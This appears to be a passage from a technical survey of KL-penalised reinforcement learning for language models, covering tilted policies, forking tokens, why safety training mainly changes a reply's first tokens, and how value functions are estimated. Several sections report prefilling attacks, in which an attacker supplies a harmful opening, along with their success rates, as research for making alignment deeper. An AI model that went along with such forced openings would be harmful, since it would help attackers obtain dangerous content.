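The tilted policy departs from the reference at forking tokens, the positions where the reference policy is uncertain and the choice of token changes the expected outcome, as measured by h. With a reward of 0 or 1, h rises with the pass rate, so comparing the pass rates after each possible token is enough to find these positions.

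*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) uses the same term for any token that the model generates with high entropy, the usual measure of how uncertain a distribution is. Its threshold is 0.672, the 80th percentile among a million sampled tokens. Entropy doesn't measure how much the choice of token affects the outcome. In an example from *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025), the entropy is high because the next word could be "company" or "company's", but the solution continues in the same way after either word.

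Such cases seem to be common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens by their function in the reasoning. Most of them are among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the rest only vary the phrasing. The evidence about h is indirect, because a token with no role in planning, such as a minus sign in a calculation, can also determine the answer.

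A fork can also have low entropy. Suppose one option has reference probability 0.01 and always leads to a pass, and the other always leads to a fail. The entropy is only 0.056 nats, but at η = 5 the tilted policy picks the rare option with probability 0.60, and its KL from the reference is 2.09 nats. A choice between two equally likely synonyms that doesn't affect the reward has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a KL of zero.

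*Reasoning Pattern Matters* instead substitutes other tokens at a position and samples continuations to measure the effect. This method is closer to the definition but needs many samples. If pass rates are near 50%, it takes about 200 continuations per option for a difference of 10 percentage points to reach two standard errors. The continuations must also come from the reference policy. In the two-token example, success rates after A and B are 0.10 and 0.60 under the reference policy but 0.55 and 0.94 under the tilted one, so the choice affects success less once the model has learned to recover from A.

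### How many positions can matter

If the expected KL summed over all positions is K nats, at most K/ε positions can have an expected KL above ε, because otherwise those positions alone would exceed the total. With η = 5 and a reward between 0 and 1, the total is at most 3.125 nats, so at most 31 positions can exceed 0.1 nats and at most 312 can exceed 0.01 nats, whatever the length of the reply. In a reply of 10,000 tokens, these are about 0.3% and 3% of the positions.

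The same argument applies even if the tilted policy departs from the reference at different positions in different texts. On average, a text sampled from the tilted policy has at most K/ε positions where the next-token KL exceeds ε.

If the KL at a position is 0.01 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any token's probability to √(0.01/2) ≈ 0.07. The tilted policy must therefore stay close to the reference at most positions of a long text. Small changes can still add up over thousands of tokens, as they do when the reward is the share of flattering tokens in the reply. The bound also allows most of the KL to fall late in the text, as it does when a solution's outcome remains undecided until its last line.

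An additive reward in a chain that keeps switching between its states has no such limit. The identity then includes the reward that the token itself earns:

KL_t = E_η[ η r_t + log h_t − log h_{t−1} ]

In the interior of the chain of plain and flattering tokens, the KL at each position is the KL rate, which was 0.162 nats at exp(η) = 2. Every interior position therefore exceeds 0.1 nats at any sequence length. The reward was also additive in the example with the rare, permanent mode, but there the first token accounted for all of the KL.

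### Where training has a gradient

The analysis so far describes the optimum, which gradient descent may not reach at every position. Qi and colleagues reported that safety training appears to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply, and Young tries to explain why.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, considers a policy π trained to minimise λ E[harm] + KL(π ‖ π_ref), where harm is a score between 0 and 1 for the finished text. With harm as a negative reward and λ = η, this is the KL-penalised objective again. Let m_t now be the expected harm after t tokens if the policy in training writes the rest. The gradient of expected harm is

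∇E[harm] = Σ_t E[ Cov( m_t, ∇ log π(y_t | y_{<t}) ) ],

where the covariance is over the choice of token t. The second term in it, called the score function, gives the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more likely.

Harm equals its initial expectation plus the steps m_s − m_{s−1}. The proof multiplies each step by the score function at token t and takes the average. Only the step at t can contribute. Earlier steps are already fixed when token t is chosen, and the score function averages to zero. Later steps average to zero whichever token is chosen at t.

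If harm depends only on the first k tokens, m_t stops changing after token k, so later positions contribute no gradient. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon. Even without an exact horizon, the squared size of the gradient contribution at position t is at most a constant times I_t, where I_t is now defined with harm as the outcome. For small λ, the KL at the optimum is of order λ² I_t, which agrees with the formula for weak tilts above.

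Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality". This is correct beyond an exact horizon, but a horizon at token k is exact only if the score ignores everything after k, because a language model gives every continuation some probability. A reply that begins to comply and then refuses would have to count as just as harmful as one that complies throughout. A judge who reads the whole reply would probably score them differently.

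If later tokens can still change the score, the optimum can be deep. Suppose that the reference policy begins to comply with a harmful request with probability 0.9 and otherwise refuses. After it begins to comply, it backs out before causing harm with probability 0.01. At η = 5, tilting against harm gives:

| | Reference policy | Tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| Begins to comply | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Backs out, after beginning to comply | 0.01 | 0.60 |
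| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The KL is 1.63 nats at the opening. At the decision to back out, it is 2.09 nats after a compliant opening, but it averages only 0.27 nats over the tilted policy's own texts because the policy seldom begins to comply. Averaging over those texts therefore makes the departure from the reference look shallow, with most of it in the opening, although an attacker who forces a compliant opening would still fail 60% of the time.

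The reference policy limits this depth. If it backs out of a long harmful passage with probability 10⁻⁶, a tilt of η = 5 raises the probability only to about 0.00015. Young calculates that raising the probability to one half requires a tilt of about 13.8.

A policy trained on its own samples is also slow to learn to back out after a compliant opening. At the start of training, the gradient of expected harm is ten times larger with respect to the log-odds of refusing at the opening than with respect to the log-odds of backing out later. If the opening adapts first, compliant openings fall from 90% to 6%, and the gradient for backing out shrinks by a factor of 15. The optimum hasn't moved, but the policy now rarely produces the compliant openings from which it could learn to back out.

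The choice of training texts can address this. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) fits the token-level rule by regression on stored texts, and shows that a policy with zero loss matches the tilted policy wherever the distribution of those texts has positive probability. Young proposes an extra penalty for failing to produce refusal words after harmful beginnings, and draws those beginnings from a separate distribution instead of from the policy.

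The formula for the KL at the optimum also assumes that each position has its own parameters, while a real network uses the same weights at every position. In an appendix, Young shows that training on early tokens can change late ones as a side effect, and argues that such changes are irrelevant to safety because they are uncorrelated with expected harm. But expected harm is constant beyond an exact horizon, so any change there would be uncorrelated with it. The proof therefore doesn't rule out side effects that make refusal more likely after a harmful beginning.

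### When the model already predicts the next token

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the same pattern to language models' tendency to continue what they have begun. Once a reply starts with "Sorry, I cannot", even a model without safety training tends to finish the refusal, so it has little to learn from later refusal tokens.

Lyu and colleagues analyse two methods that train on fixed replies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of model refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred reply in each pair relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. They assume that after some position t_c, the base model gives each next token in these replies a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of the next-token probabilities at later positions is then at most a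 constant times √(2ε), so those positions also contribute little to the SFT and DPO gradients.

A forking token must affect the outcome, and the model must be uncertain about it. In Young's account, late tokens no longer affect the outcome, although the model may be very uncertain about them. In Lyu and colleagues' account, the model is no longer uncertain about late tokens, whether or not they affect the outcome. The two accounts differ in their predictions for the free wording inside a refusal, where the harm score gives no gradient but SFT still does.

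Lyu and colleagues assume that late tokens are nearly certain, but they measured much less certainty. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply, two Llama base models gave the next token an average probability of around 0.5 after the first few positions. Lyu and colleagues describe this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption. But at ε = 0.5 the factor √(2ε) is 1, and the quantity it bounds (the sensitivity of the probabilities to the network's output scores) never exceeds 0.5 for any distribution, so the bound is uninformative. The average may combine many nearly certain tokens with some uncertain ones. If so, the argument applies to the nearly certain tokens rather than to all late positions.

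Their theorem for many training steps also limits how far training can move the parameters in total. If the late distributions must stay within 0.01 of the base model, and the network's output scores are no more sensitive to the parameters at early positions than at late ones, the same limit keeps any early token's probability from changing by more than about 0.07, which is too little to turn compliance into refusal. So the theorem gives a reason why training changes late tokens slowly, but it doesn't show that they stay unchanged when training runs long enough to change the opening.

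*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration to position itself. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so they receive gradient from more terms of the loss than late tokens do. This explanation would apply to any training on sequences, regardless of where the outcome is decided.

### Can standard objectives act deeper?

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used DPO to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without built-in safety behaviour. They measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, the average fall was 3.3 under standard DPO, a factor of about 27 in probability. It was 9.0 when they used the same loss with a curriculum, which trains in three stages from easy to hard examples and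 makes the current policy the new reference after each stage.

The behaviour changed too. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks when the attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful reply.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
| Standard DPO | 41.6 | 60.0 | 34.2 |
| Gradually adding harder examples, fixed reference | 35.4 | 44.6 | 19.6 |
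| Three-stage curriculum, updated reference | 29.1 | 23.5 | 15.3 |

These results contradict the broad claim that standard objectives cannot change a model's behavior beyond the opening. Even standard DPO made the models much more likely to avoid harm after a harmful beginning, and changing only the selection of training examples helped further. The third row is the cleaner comparison, because updating the reference also weakens the penalty. If each stage reached the optimum for the same reward at the same β, three stages would produce a total tilt of 3η from the original model.

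The results are consistent with the covariance formula. The formula averages over the policy's own texts, while rejected replies give DPO a gradient at harmful beginnings whether or not the policy still produces them. DPO also gradually makes the policy less certain of rejected tokens. The gradient that lowers a rejected token's probability is proportional to one minus that probability, so it grows as the token becomes less likely.

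Reinforcement learning with a later decision gives evidence on whether position or outcome determines where the policy departs from the reference. *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) has a model assess the user's intent, then write a decision such as "comply" or "refuse" before replying. In one version, a rule rewards the model if the decision matches the known nature of the conversation and some reply follows, so the content of the reply can't affect the reward. The KL between the trained and untrained models, both given the same instructions, is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades during the reply.

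If position alone determined where training acts, the peak should be at the first token. The fade after the decision fits both remaining accounts, because the reply usually follows from the decision. Ma and colleagues found that forcing a "refuse" label gave a safe reply every time, even before training. Placing the decision after the reply would separate the accounts better, because the label would still determine the reward but the model could no longer settle it early in its output.

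## Where does training measurably change the next-token distributions?

With a bounded terminal reward, the tilted policy can differ substantially from the reference policy at only a limited number of positions. Researchers can check for this pattern in real training by giving the same partial text to a model before and after training and comparing the two next-token distributions. In the available measurements, reinforcement learning leaves most positions almost unchanged, but in at least one model the total change is far larger than an exact tilt would need.

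### Most positions barely change

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, gives the most detailed comparison. It compares the open model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, which restricts changes to the policy more tightly. Each trained model answered the problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, 32 times. Meng and colleagues then computed the base and trained models' next-token distributions at every token of these answers.

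They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. If P and Q are the two next-token distributions and M is their average, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M).

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence lies between 0 and log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. For example, if two tokens each have probability 0.5 and training raises one of them to 0.9, the JS divergence is 0.10, which is the threshold for "high divergence" in most of their analyses.

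The divergence between the next-token distributions before and after training is near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found similarly sparse changes in Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and on science questions.

These figures are for distributions truncated by top-p sampling at 0.7, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 0.7 and then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Truncation can hide a change. If there are only two possible tokens and training raises the likelier one from 0.71 to 0.99, both truncated distributions put all their probability on that token, so the measured divergence is zero, while the divergence between the full distributions is 0.094. Truncation can also exaggerate a change. If the most likely token rises from 0.69 to 0.71 and the second most likely starts at 0.20, the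 second drops out of the truncated distribution and the measured divergence is 0.085. Meng and colleagues repeated the measurement with estimates of the full distributions, and most positions still had near-zero divergence. Truncation therefore doesn't explain the sparsity, though it may affect the exact percentages.

Meng and colleagues also applied supervised fine-tuning to the same base model, using 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes extended over the whole response. That fits the theory, because imitating another model means matching its wording at every token, so the KL divergence can grow with length as it does under an additive reward, whereas a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on the wording. The two methods also differ in which model generated the training texts,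 so the comparison doesn't show which feature of reinforcement learning makes its changes sparse.

### The start and the end of a response

The average divergence is highest near the start of a response, falls through the middle and rises modestly towards the end. Meng and colleagues link the early peak to decisions about the overall approach, and the late rise to answer formatting and stopping. Individual responses vary a lot, with large changes scattered throughout.

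Under the exact tilt, the KL doesn't have to peak early. In the earlier example of a solution with 50 steps that must all succeed, it was spread almost evenly across the steps.

The theory could account for the late rise, even though the answer is usually settled by then, because a checker may recognise an answer only in a required format. If the base model uses that format after 70% of correct solutions, a very strong tilt raises this to 100%, which adds a KL divergence of log(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats after a correct solution. After a wrong solution, the format doesn't affect the reward, so an exact tilt wouldn't change the base model's formatting. The position curves average over correct and wrong responses, so they can't show whether the trained models change their formatting only after correct solutions. A network that uses the same weights for both cases probably uses the required format for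 all its answers.

### Confident predictions

A tilt usually changes little at positions where the reference policy is nearly certain. Consistent with this, most low-divergence positions have low entropy. Under SimpleRL, high divergence occurs mainly where the base model was uncertain. DAPO also changes some predictions that the base model was confident about.

Even at high-divergence positions, training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible. The trained model's top token is among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model assigns that token a probability below 0.01 in about 5% of cases for DAPO and almost never for SimpleRL.

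The tilt formula allows such reversals only in particular circumstances. Let p be the base model's pass rate given the text so far, and p_a its pass rate once token a follows. For a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of a by

(1 + (e^η − 1) p_a) / (1 + (e^η − 1) p) ≤ 1/p.

At any tilt strength, an exact tilt can multiply a token's probability by at most 1/p, where p is the base model's pass rate at that point. It would therefore overturn a confident prediction only where the base model was almost sure to fail. For example, it could raise a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 only where the pass rate was at most 2%.

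Such points may be common on AIME 2024, where the base model gets only 8% of answers right. But the measurements follow the trained model's own solutions, which may already be likely to lead to a correct answer. Testing whether the reversals are compatible with the theory would require sampling continuations from the base model at those positions.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

Divergence alone doesn't show that a change affects the answer. To test whether it does, Meng and colleagues generated text with one model and switched to the other for a single token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. The thresholds for the 32-billion-parameter models were between 0.03 and 0.10. After a given number of switches, the first model completed the response alone.

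The table gives the average number of switches that changed the token, that number as a share of the response, and the accuracies before and after the switches.

| Training, exam | Trained-model tokens put into base-model text | Accuracy | Base-model tokens put into trained-model text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
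| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Replacing a small share of tokens is enough to recover or remove the whole gain from training. Accuracy changes gradually as the number of replacements grows, and even the first few have a measurable effect, so the gain doesn't depend on a single token.

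The mixed policy is close to the trained model by construction, so the recovery is less surprising than the small shares suggest. The policy follows the trained model wherever that model differs from the base model by more than the threshold, and everywhere else the two models are similar anyway. The experiment mainly shows that the differences below the threshold matter little. Accuracy recovers without them and falls to the base model's level when they are the only changes left.

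On AIME 2025, the mixed policy for SimpleRL scored between one and two percentage points higher than the trained model. Meng and colleagues suggest that mixing may avoid some of the trained model's failures, but the difference is within sampling error for 30 problems with 32 responses each.

A training experiment by Meng and colleagues gives weaker evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO and gave more weight to the tokens whose distributions were changing most. Average accuracy on three competitions rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, and they take this as evidence that these tokens are important. However, accuracy rose almost as much, to 44.9%, when they gave more weight to the tokens that were changing least, so the experiment doesn't show that either group matters more.

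### Too much change for an exact tilt

The swapping experiment also allows a rough comparison with the total KL of an exact tilt. For any two distributions,

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ 2 · JS(P, Q).

This is because R = M minimises ½ KL(P ‖ R) + ½ KL(Q ‖ R), and setting R = Q gives ½ KL(P ‖ Q).

In the DAPO experiment on AIME 2024, the mixed policy drew an average of 410 tokens per response from the trained model, including draws that matched the base model's choice. The JS divergence was above 0.08 at each of these positions, so the KL was above 0.16 nats. The mixed policy's total KL from the base model is therefore at least 410 · 0.16 ≈ 66 nats.

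An exact tilt towards correct answers would require far less total KL divergence from the base model. If the base model solves a problem 8.2% of the time, the total KL is at most log(1/0.082) ≈ 2.5 nats, even when the tilted policy always succeeds. Reaching 44%, as the mixed policy does on average, would take only about 0.5 nats. For a problem that the base model solves once in a million attempts, the limit is only 13.8 nats.

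The same calculation for SimpleRL gives at least 75 · 0.06 = 4.5 nats, which is above the limit for a pass rate of 8.2% but just below the limit for 1%. Since pass rates differ between problems, the SimpleRL result may be compatible with an exact tilt. The DAPO result is incompatible with one, at least if correctness is the only reward.

DAPO's objective has no KL penalty, so it gives no reason to expect an exact tilt. Every policy that always earns the full reward is optimal, however far it is from the base model. A KL penalty therefore can't explain why DAPO's changes are sparse. They are more likely sparse because training starts at the base model and changes it in small steps, using text that the model itself produces.

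A comparison of two DAPO runs supports this explanation. DAPO limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio of new to old token probabilities. Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an upper clipping parameter of 0.28 and with 0.20. The run with the lower setting changed the next-token distribution at fewer positions, but its largest changes were bigger. Both runs used the same base model and no KL penalty, so the difference must come from the training algorithm rather than from the optimum of a penalised objective.

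### Training only on uncertain tokens

Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, tested how much high-entropy tokens contribute to training. They trained each of three Qwen3 base models twice with DAPO, once using updates from all tokens and once using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Base model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
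|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |

Training only on the other 80% gave much worse results.

The size of the gradient explains part of this. At a position where one token has probability 0.99, the expected squared gradient of the log-probability with respect to the network's output scores is about 0.02. Where two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.5. Most tokens that are nearly certain therefore contribute little to the update, so leaving them out should do little harm. This does not explain the gains for the two larger models, which Wang and colleagues suggest came from better exploration. The restricted runs also produced longer responses, which may have contributed.

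Training largely preserved where the base model was uncertain. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained for 1,360 steps, 86.7% of the positions in the top 20% by entropy were the same before and after training. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 20%.

This is consistent with the finding that DAPO overturns some confident predictions. About half of the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample have an entropy below 0.01 nats, so even if training changes only a tiny fraction of such tokens, they can make up a noticeable part of the changed positions.

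### Tokens that change the chance of success

Other studies look for tokens that change the chance of success, which they estimate by sampling continuations.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for such "pivotal tokens". The search estimates the success rate at the beginning and end of a segment of a solution. If the rate changes by more than a threshold, the search splits the segment and repeats the test on each part until it reaches single tokens. It can miss a rise and a fall that cancel within one segment. Microsoft used the tokens it found to build preference pairs, in which two different next tokens follow the same partial solution. It kept only questions with a success rate between 20% and 80%, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy or very hard questions.

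A more exhaustive approach is to test every token. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,610 solutions, one from each of seven models for each of 230 mathematics problems. They sampled 64 continuations at each position to estimate the success rate, and called a token a cliff if the rate fell by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error. 358 of the solutions contained at least one cliff, and about a third of those still reached the correct answer.

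Ko and colleagues tested whether cliffs cause failures by sampling new continuations of incorrect solutions from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it. These continuations were independent of the ones used to find the cliff, so the difference isn't a result of selecting unusually low estimates.

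Many individual cliffs are probably false alarms, however. Suppose the chosen token had probability q. The success rate before it is an average over all possible next tokens, so choosing this one lowers the rate by

(1 − q) · (success rate after the other tokens − success rate after this token).

Ko and colleagues classify many cliffs as "deterministic", meaning that the token had a probability q above 0.99. The true drop at such a token can't exceed 0.01, but a cliff requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18, so these estimated drops must come almost entirely from sampling error. Deterministic cliffs make up 48% of the cliffs for Qwen3-8B and 22% for Llama-3.1-8B. So many errors are plausible because the method runs a test at every token. If the true success rate stays at 50%, the method will report a false cliff every few hundred tokens.

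Ko and colleagues conclude from the share of deterministic cliffs that larger models make fewer random sampling errors and more confident mistakes. The false alarms undermine this conclusion, but the result for uncertain positions is more reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, tokens at uncertain positions that were not the model's most likely token make up 5% of all tokens but 53% of cliffs, as one would expect if real forks require uncertainty.

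Late in a solution, high entropy may no longer mark a fork. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines a long solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think that ends in the correct answer. Of ten forks chosen by entropy, six are in the final part, where all sampled continuations succeed whatever the wording. The paper's method places all ten in the first 26% of the solution, where the estimated success rate varies between 0.62 and 1. This is one illustrative example, with 16 continuations per estimate.

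*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) compares resampling from a partial solution with starting again under the same total token budget. The states that follow sharp transitions could almost always be reached from scratch within that budget. A high success rate after a partial solution therefore doesn't show that the partial solution contains a rare insight. This doesn't affect the h-function, but it matters for explaining why the chance of success is high.

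These studies locate forks within one model's solutions, while Meng and colleagues locate differences between two models. A direct test of the theory would make both measurements at the same positions.

### The first tokens in safety training

In safety-trained chat models, the change is more concentrated at the opening. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B by computing the KL divergence at each token of harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. For both models, it was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

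Lyu and colleagues describe a tendency to finish a refusal, and another measurement shows how strong it is in these base models. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%.

Qi and colleagues computed the position curve on harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it shows how differently the two models would continue an answer that is already harmful. It doesn't measure the theory's KL at each position, which is an average over the trained model's own texts. The safety-trained models would almost never write these harmful answers.

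Bach and colleagues report in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that, for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, the per-token KL between the trained and base models falls from about 1.8 nats at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. If the KL in a 100-token reply were 1.8 nats at each of the first five tokens and 0.5 at each of the other 95, the first five would contribute about 9 nats and the rest about 48. Most of the total KL could therefore come after the first few tokens, even though the per-token KL is highest there.

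The total would also be much larger than a tilt towards harmless replies requires. The Llama-2 base model answers harmlessly 31% of the time on average. For a request with that rate, conditioning on a harmless reply gives a KL divergence from the base model of only log(1/0.31) ≈ 1.2 nats. The difference between a base model and its chat version includes everything the model learned about following instructions, layout and style, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of a safety reward.

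Bach and colleagues also count "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model. Most of the frequent ones are punctuation, formatting and common words. In harmful contexts, the count falls from 45 at the first positions to 35 by about the fifteenth token and stays there. In harmless contexts, it falls from 30 to 25. The counts come from comparing a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model, so part of the difference may be between the two releases. The decline in harmless contexts suggests that some of the concentration at the opening comes from chat training in general rather than from learning to refuse.

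## What goes wrong when the h-function is only estimated?

Methods that steer a real language model during generation have to estimate h. They sample endings, train a network to predict h, or generate many texts in parallel and reweight them as they grow. Even an estimate that is correct on average can produce the wrong policy.

### Averaging over sampled endings

The most direct method estimates h separately for each candidate next token:

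1. Append the candidate to the text so far.
2. Let the reference policy finish the text k times. Each completion is a rollout.
3. Score the finished texts and average exp(η r) over them.

The sampler then multiplies each candidate's reference probability by its estimate ĥ and rescales. With 20 candidates per position and 64 rollouts per candidate, a single 1,000-token reply requires generating about 640 million tokens.

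How many rollouts are enough depends on the relative variance, which is the variance divided by the squared mean. For one rollout from the start of the text, it is

E_ref[ exp(2ηr) ] / E_ref[ exp(ηr) ]² − 1.

The numerator is the normalising constant at twice the tilt strength. With an additive reward over T tokens, the relative variance therefore grows like

exp( T · [Λ(2η) − 2Λ(η)] ).

The exponent is never negative, because Λ is convex and Λ(0) = 0. In the chain of plain and flattering tokens at exp(η) = 2, it is 0.291 per token, which gives a relative variance of about two million over 50 tokens. An exact calculation, starting after a plain token, gives 1.5 million, so reducing the standard error to 10% of h would take about 150 million rollouts.

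The variance somewhat overstates the difficulty. It comes mostly from texts typical of a tilt at 2η, in which about 89% of tokens are flattering, while h itself comes mostly from less rare texts with about 58% flattering tokens. By the earlier rule of thumb, k needs to be well above exp(KL), which is about 2,400 here. But exp(KL) also grows exponentially with length, and at 100 tokens it is about eight million.

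A bounded terminal reward avoids this growth. If the reward lies in an interval of width B, the relative variance of one rollout is at most sinh²(ηB/2), whatever the length of the text. At η = 5 and B = 1 this bound is 36.6, so 3,700 rollouts are always enough for a relative standard error of 10% or less. A pass/fail reward reaches this bound when the pass rate is 0.7%.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

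The average ĥ is unbiased, but its logarithm is not. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality

E[ log ĥ ] ≤ log E[ ĥ ] = log h,

and the estimated soft value (1/η) log ĥ is too low on average. With one rollout, it is just the reward of that rollout, so its mean is the ordinary expected reward. As k grows, the mean rises from the expected reward to the soft value.

Most of the shortfall comes from rare successes. Suppose 1% of a partial text's endings pass a check and η = 5, so that h = 2.47 and the soft value is 0.18. With 16 rollouts, there is an 85% chance that none passes, which gives ĥ = 1. If exactly one passes, ĥ is 10.2, about four times too high. The estimated soft value averages 0.07 instead of 0.18. A sampler that uses these estimates usually can't distinguish this text from one that can never pass, and occasionally overrates it.

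### Learning a value function

A trained network can share information between texts. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, describe the common procedure:

1. Sample finished texts from the reference policy and score them.
2. Cut each text at various positions.
3. Train a network to predict exp(η r) from the part before the cut, by minimising the squared error.

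With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best prediction is h. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) lists other ways to estimate h. One trains a classifier to tell beginnings of tilted texts from beginnings of reference texts, since the ratio of a beginning's probability under the tilted model to its probability under the reference model is h up to a constant factor. Another penalises a network when its prediction for a beginning differs from the average of its predictions after one more token.

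Some methods also change the quantity they estimate. In the practical version of PITA, Bobbili and colleagues train a network to predict how often an ending beats the one the reference policy writes by always choosing its most likely token. They then put this average win probability into the formula, whereas the exact rule would apply the formula to each ending and average the results. At tilt strengths of 1 or more, this substitution can only lower the estimate, and the drop is largest where a few endings are much better than the rest.

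A small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. In the earlier example of a rare mode with a small advantage, the reference policy enters the mode with probability 0.001, while the tilted policy does so with probability 0.96. A network's estimate of h could be badly wrong in that mode and still have a tiny average error on reference texts. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a bound on the average relative error over reference texts is not enough for any efficient algorithm to sample well. Their guarantees require accuracy on texts from the tilted policy, which appear least often in the network's training data.

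### Small errors multiply along the text

Suppose each token is a, b or c with equal reference probability, and the tilt excludes every text that contains c. The tilted policy samples a and b equally often. Let the estimate ĥ be 10% too high whenever the text ends in a, and exact otherwise. The sampler then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.524. In 100 tokens it produces about 52 a's on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice. In 10,000 tokens it produces about 5,238 instead of 5,000, an excess of almost five standard deviations. Rohatgi and colleagues use this construction to show that an error of size ε can move the sampled distribution far from the tilted one once the length is around 1/ε².

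The factors of the exact h cancel along the text only because h before a token is the average of h after it. An estimate ĥ generally lacks this property, so each rescaling leaves a small error that later steps don't remove. If ĥ is the exact h-function of a slightly different reward, the factors still cancel, and the sampler follows the tilted policy for that reward. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why value functions defined through a second language model's probabilities seem to guide token choices better than those learned by regression.

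Zhu and Lu measure the mismatch between ĥ and its average one step later, which they call the Bellman error. They prove that sampling takes only polynomial time if this error is about 1/T, where T is the number of steps, but can take time exponential in T if the error is larger. This threshold is plausible because relative errors of 1/T multiply over T steps to at most (1 + 1/T)^T, which is less than e. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the threshold is an error of about 0.1% per token. If the steps are whole sentences, T is smaller, so a larger error per step is allowed.

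An estimate can also be reasonably accurate everywhere and still give the sampler no guidance. In another example by Rohatgi and colleagues, each token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies the weight of the text by e. The estimate for a text is the exact h-function of the same text without its last token, which is always within a factor of two of the correct value. But both candidates for the next token get the same estimate, so the sampler reproduces the reference policy exactly. Its KL-penalised objective is 0.50 per token, while the optimum is 0.62.

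### Deleting tokens

The late estimate still contains useful information, because it shows whether the previous token was a good choice. Rohatgi and colleagues exploit this with a sampler called VGB, which can delete tokens. At each step it either appends token a, with weight π_ref(a | text) · ĥ(text, a), or deletes the last token, with weight ĥ(text). (To guarantee convergence, it also stays where it is half the time.)

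The walk is reversible because the weight for appending a token a, times the reference probability of the shorter text, equals the weight for deleting a, times the reference probability of the longer text. Both products are π_ref(text, a) · ĥ(text, a). In the long run, the walk therefore visits each finished text in proportion to π_ref · exp(ηr), provided that it uses the true reward for finished texts. Errors in ĥ at unfinished texts affect only how fast the walk approaches these proportions. If ĥ is always within a constant factor of h, producing a text of T tokens takes on the order of T³ steps, or T² with a modification.

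The experiments are small. Rohatgi and colleagues had a half-billion-parameter language model write test cases for a Python function, and compared the lengths of the test cases with those under the exact conditional distribution. The error was 70 (standard error 8) with deletion and 92 (standard error 7) without it. The methods were about equal on the other two measures, the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests. With a trained value function in the task with a, b and c, deletion gave a lower KL divergence from the tilted policy, and its advantage grew with length.

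### Carrying weighted texts forward

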